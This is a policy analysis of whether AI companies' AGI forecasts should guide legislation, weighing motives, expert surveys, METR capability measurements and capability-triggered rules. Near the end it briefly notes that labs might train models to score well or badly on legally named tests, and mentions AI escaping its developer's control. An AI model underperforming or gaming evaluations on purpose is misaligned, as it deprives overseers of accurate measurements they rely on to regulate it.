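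An experiment could separate the effects of a forecast and an incident. Researchers would randomly assign officials to read about the intrusion, a company forecast, both or neither, and then ask whether Congress should require developers to be able to shut down their models. If *s* is the share who say yes in each group, the extra effect of reading both is

(s_both − s_incident) − (s_forecast − s_neither).

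A positive result would mean the forecast mattered more to people who had read about the intrusion, as the argument about interpretation predicts. A result near zero would mean the two had separate effects. This comparison uses four averages instead of two, so each group must be about twice as large as in a simple experiment. To detect a difference of three percentage points under the assumptions used earlier for state legislators, researchers would need about 3,500 people per group, or 14,000 in total. That is almost twice the number of state legislators in the US.

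## Whether company forecasts are a sound basis for policy

A forecast that leads legislators to treat a computer break-in as a warning does some good if it is roughly right, and may do harm if it is wrong. Many critics think officials should give company forecasts very little weight. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, urged policymakers to be "doubly suspicious" of industry proposals that center on AGI. The critics' argument runs roughly like this:

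1. AI companies profit when people believe AGI is near.
2. Most researchers outside the companies disagree with them.
3. The term "AGI" is so vague that nobody can show a forecast to be wrong.
4. Officials who rely on the forecasts therefore serve the companies' interests.

The conclusion is much weaker if the forecasts are right, because an official who acts on an accurate forecast can serve the public even if a company also benefits. The argument therefore depends on how likely the forecasts are to be right and whether officials have anything better to use.

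### What a motive proves

The companies have a financial motive to forecast AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into the computing power that the largest companies need. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that the companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending, according to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, an unsigned repost of a news story.

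However, AI Now overstates what the companies have said. It claims that they constantly describe AGI as "months or weeks away", but most of their public forecasts up to early 2025 ranged from one to ten years.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) defines "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future. Because nobody can check the promise, investors stay interested for much longer than they do with ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. He thinks that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between labs.

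He supports this with quotations from AI leaders but doesn't compare their forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. In one example, he places the open letter calling for a pause six days after Altman's first Senate hearing, though by his own dates the letter came nearly eight weeks before it. A proper test would list every dated forecast and every funding round, and check whether forecasts became bolder just before companies raised money. Amodei would be a difficult case for the theory, because his forecast date has hardly moved since October 2024, even though Anthropic went through a huge stock market flotation in that time, and because a forecast for 2026 or 2027 is easier to check than one with no date.

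A strong motive to make a forecast weakens it as evidence without making it false, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is less than five years away, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a chief executive has a 90% chance of forecasting this if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Hearing the forecast multiplies the official's odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the estimate to about 27%. For a scientist with no commercial interest, the chances might be 70% and 10%, so the same forecast would multiply the odds by 7 and raise the estimate to about 64%. These numbers are invented, but as long as the executive is somewhat more likely to make the forecast if it is true, hearing it should raise the official's estimate a little.

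A reader made a similar point in the comments on *AGI Hype*, an online post that calls the industry's forecasts a "policy red herring". The reader thought AGI was imminent and saw no reason to change that view just because such predictions also work as hype. The author replied that AGI might well be near, but that officials should base that conclusion on research across the field, not on what Sam Altman says. The two positions are compatible, and the author's advice is sound whether or not AGI is near.

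### Reasons to listen to the builders

The people who build AI see models months before anyone else. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization concerned about AI risk, reviews forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The review says company leaders have been "among the most right about recent progress", though too optimistic. It suggests progress will probably be slower than they expect, but perhaps by only a few years. Musk, for example, was clearly too optimistic when he forecast that AI would be smarter than the smartest person in 2025.

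Recent evidence suggests that this inside knowledge matters. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

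Tom Davidson, who has built models of how AI could speed up AI research, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". He moved strongly toward shorter timelines. His view on whether progress would then keep accelerating changed less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. If an outside specialist changes his mind on seeing what a lab already knew, the lab's leaders had information that he lacked.

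But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested to Barfield that this alone might explain much of the gap between academics' and executives' forecasts. The executives could be sincere and still be an unrepresentative group.

Some forecasts could also lead to rules that would cost the companies money. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and Sanders used Amodei's warning about office jobs to argue for halting the construction of data centers. A company that cared only about sales could have told Congress that AI was useful and harmless. But Kersting thinks the companies are saying that AI is "so dangerous that only I can operate it", which would leave everyone else dependent on them. A license can also protect a large company from smaller rivals that can't afford to apply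 for one.

Officials can partly judge the credibility of a company's forecast by looking at what the company requests along with it. The forecast is more credible if the request would burden the company, and would burden it even more if the forecast proved right. Anthropic's leaked bill is mixed evidence on this test, since it would have required independent evaluations but prevented the regulator from raising its standards as AI improved.

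People without a stake in the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and former OpenAI staff such as William Saunders, also expect or fear that very capable AI will come soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, has moved his forecast later as well as earlier, and someone selling AI would have little reason to delay it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reported that he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. By the middle of 2026 their group's timelines had shortened slightly more, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

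Forecasters outside the companies are not fully independent of them either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. They add that forecasts can affect the outcome. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers then planned around his prediction because anyone who missed the target would fall behind. Similarly, AGI may arrive sooner if forecasts of it attract money and researchers.

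### What other researchers expect

Critics in 2025 relied heavily on a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published that March. Of the 475 AI researchers who answered, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now also cites 84% as the share who thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI.

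Salvaggio's title, that most researchers don't believe AGI is imminent, doesn't quite follow from this. The researchers behind the 76% figure were judging a method, not estimating when AGI would arrive. Someone could think that scaling would fail and still expect a new technique to produce AGI within five years. It is also unclear what counted as a "current approach". Since the survey, labs have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which some respondents might have considered a form of scaling and others a new method. Salvaggio also reports that 77% preferred AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to the direct pursuit of AGI, but that is a view about what researchers should do, not a forecast.

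Forecast dates from surveys have been later than the companies' dates, but the survey dates are getting earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The most useful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have very good forecasting records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times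 as much as a person.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These experts disagree with Altman's date of January 2029, although a system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without meeting theirs.

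The panel was forecasting what its own members would agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute had already corrected its account of an earlier result, after confusion between panelists' own probabilities and their guesses about what the panel would say. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* had used the panel's first report to argue that the average expert disagreed with the companies.

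Experts can also be too cautious. The panel estimated the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median estimate was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from the Mythos result would take fewer than one and a half doublings, or about five months if the figure doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's main measure has recently done.

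An official who trusted only these experts would still have reason to prepare. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be comparable to agriculture's, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Governments plan for much less likely events. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared AGI to the possibility of aliens arriving by 2030, which he thought people would spend some time planning for.

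### Two forecasts for 2026

Critics are right that the term "AGI" is vague. Salvaggio describes an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, moved from defining it as a system that does "basically anything" a person can do at a computer to one that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio thinks the second definition would include a calculator. The meaning is still changing. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute, suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of AI agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model, in which case testing one model at a time would miss it.

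Vague forecasts are hard to score, but two that officials heard or made in 2025 are specific enough to try. Jack Clark told the House committee on China that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" and that extremely powerful systems would be built within about 18 months, or by the end of December 2026. Ursula von der Leyen expected AI to "approach human reasoning" in 2026. As of December 5, neither period has quite ended.

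The strongest evidence for the companies' forecasts comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood since 1946. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. That problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. Few if any living mathematicians could have matched these results.

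METR's measurements also support the companies' forecasts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. The comparable figure in March 2025 was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

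All of this work has checkable answers, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning. AI does less well when success is a matter of judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't reliably tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one, it would be odd to call its reasoning human-level.

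Google DeepMind's own figures, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), show that AI wrote most of the lab's production code in October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About six weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, since AI could be helping a great deal while people still direct it, but they give very different impressions of what was driving DeepMind's progress.

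The verdict on each forecast depends on how one reads it:

| Reading of the forecast | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen: AI comes close to people at some difficult reasoning | Right, and arguably already right in 2025 | AI has solved famous open problems |
| Von der Leyen: AI comes close to people at every kind of reasoning | Doubtful | Weak results on tasks that need judgment |
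| Clark: a lab could build AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Undecided | Clear in mathematics, less clear in biology, engineering and writing |
| Clark: a lab has built AI that also works alone for weeks | Not shown | Public models manage about 27 hours, half the time |
| Either one, taken as a forecast of AGI under OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Nobody has shown that AI outperforms people at most paid work |

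Von der Leyen's forecast was safer because "approach" is such a weak claim. Clark's was riskier and looks better than most people would have guessed in June 2025, even if it turns out to be a year or two early. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes the ability to work for days or weeks, so brilliance at mathematics alone would not fulfil Clark's forecast.

His word "buildable" makes the forecast hard to check, though. If no lab announces powerful AI by early 2027, he could say that one might have built it with more money or less caution. Labs also keep their strongest models private for a time, so the public may not learn whether he was right until well after the deadline. Later in the same hearing he said "are going to be built", which is much easier to check.

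One or two results can't establish how reliable company forecasts are in general. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, since most people think it hasn't arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past forecasts that had failed.

### Whether talk of AGI crowds out present harms

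Critics also argue that AGI forecasts do damage even if they are right, because they distract officials from harms that AI already causes. Evidence can support or weaken this causal claim. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI, and these effects together distract from present harms.

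For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

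They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the point about motives applies to them too. Their evidence also doesn't rule out distraction, because a governor who signed several bills on deepfakes might have signed more if nobody had been discussing extinction. To rule it out, they would need to estimate what would have happened without that discussion.

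The evidence from Congress is mixed on whether AGI forecasts distract legislators from AI's present harms. Josh Hawley demanded documents about chatbots and teenagers in 2025, and cited the risk of extinction when he investigated OpenAI a year later. For him, the two concerns seem to have gone together. Congress also passed a law against intimate deepfakes while it was hearing the firmest predictions of when AGI would arrive. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction among the public in their experiments, but committee time is scarcer than public concern, so the same may not be true of Congress. A researcher could measure the trade-off by checking whether members who begin to talk about AGI then sponsor fewer bills on privacy, discrimination or fraud than similar members who don't.

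*AGI Hype* argues that it is in AI companies' interest for legislators to concentrate on AGI. If AGI never arrives, rules written for narrow AI would limit the companies' power, while rules written only for AGI would leave them nearly free to profit from ordinary products. The argument assumes that AGI rules do nothing until AGI exists. But Sanders's proposed pause would apply to any system trained with enough computing power, so it would cost the companies a great deal even if AGI never came.

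AI Now describes a distraction that Swoboda and colleagues barely address, because it comes from the promise of AGI rather than fear of it. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, has argued that people won't organize themselves to solve climate change, so building more data centers and letting AI work on the problem is more likely to succeed. This reasoning makes the prospect of AGI a reason to accept harm now. The forecast date matters much more to this argument than to arguments about extinction. If AGI is three years away, a solution might justify the extra emissions in the meantime, but if it is thirty years away, those emissions would mostly add to the harm. Officials who hear Schmidt's argument should therefore ask when he expects AGI and what evidence he has.

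### What officials could use instead

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The RAND team rates specific AGI dates as a weak signal, and trends in computing power, investment and the general shift toward earlier dates as strong ones. Investment is a questionable choice because investors may be responding to the forecasts that officials want to check. The RAND report also has an awkward link to the companies, because its researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for most of the drafting, which they directed, checked and revised.

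Officials can use independent evaluations to learn what existing models can do, but the evaluators need to be truly independent of the companies. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its new model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking and released a substantially different version to users.

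Good measurements can also be misread. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people posting METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks behind it are largely software engineering. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworks METR's data to include more of the uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model rated at 27 hours, the range is about 12 to 62 hours.

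Forecasting contests have the advantage of checking predictions against what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a 2025 contest in which 421 people predicted that year's AI progress. Most were fairly new to the field. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on the companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They also expected AI to matter more to the public than it did. Such contests can show who is good at predicting the next year, but someone who correctly predicts test scores a year ahead can still be wrong about AGI. A legislator would learn more from conditional questions, such as how a testing requirement would change the chance of a serious accident.

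Disclosure duties would address the companies' main advantage, which is knowing things others don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both how useful access can be and how a company can limit it. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. A law could require labs to give such evidence to a government body in confidence. It could also require every lab to report the same figures, such as the share of code changes made without human help, so that if DeepMind described its progress one way in October and another in November, others would have figures to judge by.

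With measurements like these, legislators could write rules that take effect when AI reaches a stated ability, whatever the year. Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds for revising plans that assume AGI is far off: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Take two working weeks, or 80 hours, as the first threshold. If METR's figure of 27 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the time needed is

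3.6 × log₂(80/27) ≈ 5.6 months,

which would be about May 2027. An error of 2.3 times in the task lengths would move that date by only about four months, to somewhere between the turn of the year and September. A threshold based on an uncertain measurement can therefore still give useful notice when progress is this fast. But METR counts success half the time, and a legislator might reasonably want 80% or 95% before calling a system able to do the work, which would delay the trigger.

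Labs might also train models to score well, or badly, on whatever test the law named. Officials would need tests that change often and that labs can't see in advance. The threshold for AI research is more directly relevant to a sudden acceleration, but nobody outside the labs can currently measure whether a model has reached it.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security rules to what models can do and help for workers to changes in the labor market, while public investment in research would continue regardless. A retraining program could start after job losses appear and still help people, but a rule against an AI system escaping its developer's control would need to be in place before the first serious case.

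Timelines still matter for a law with triggers, because Congress would have to pass it before AI reached the threshold. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. A legislator who thinks there is even a 20% chance that those forecasts are right has a reason to write the rules now, without deciding whether Clark or the median expert is closer to the truth.
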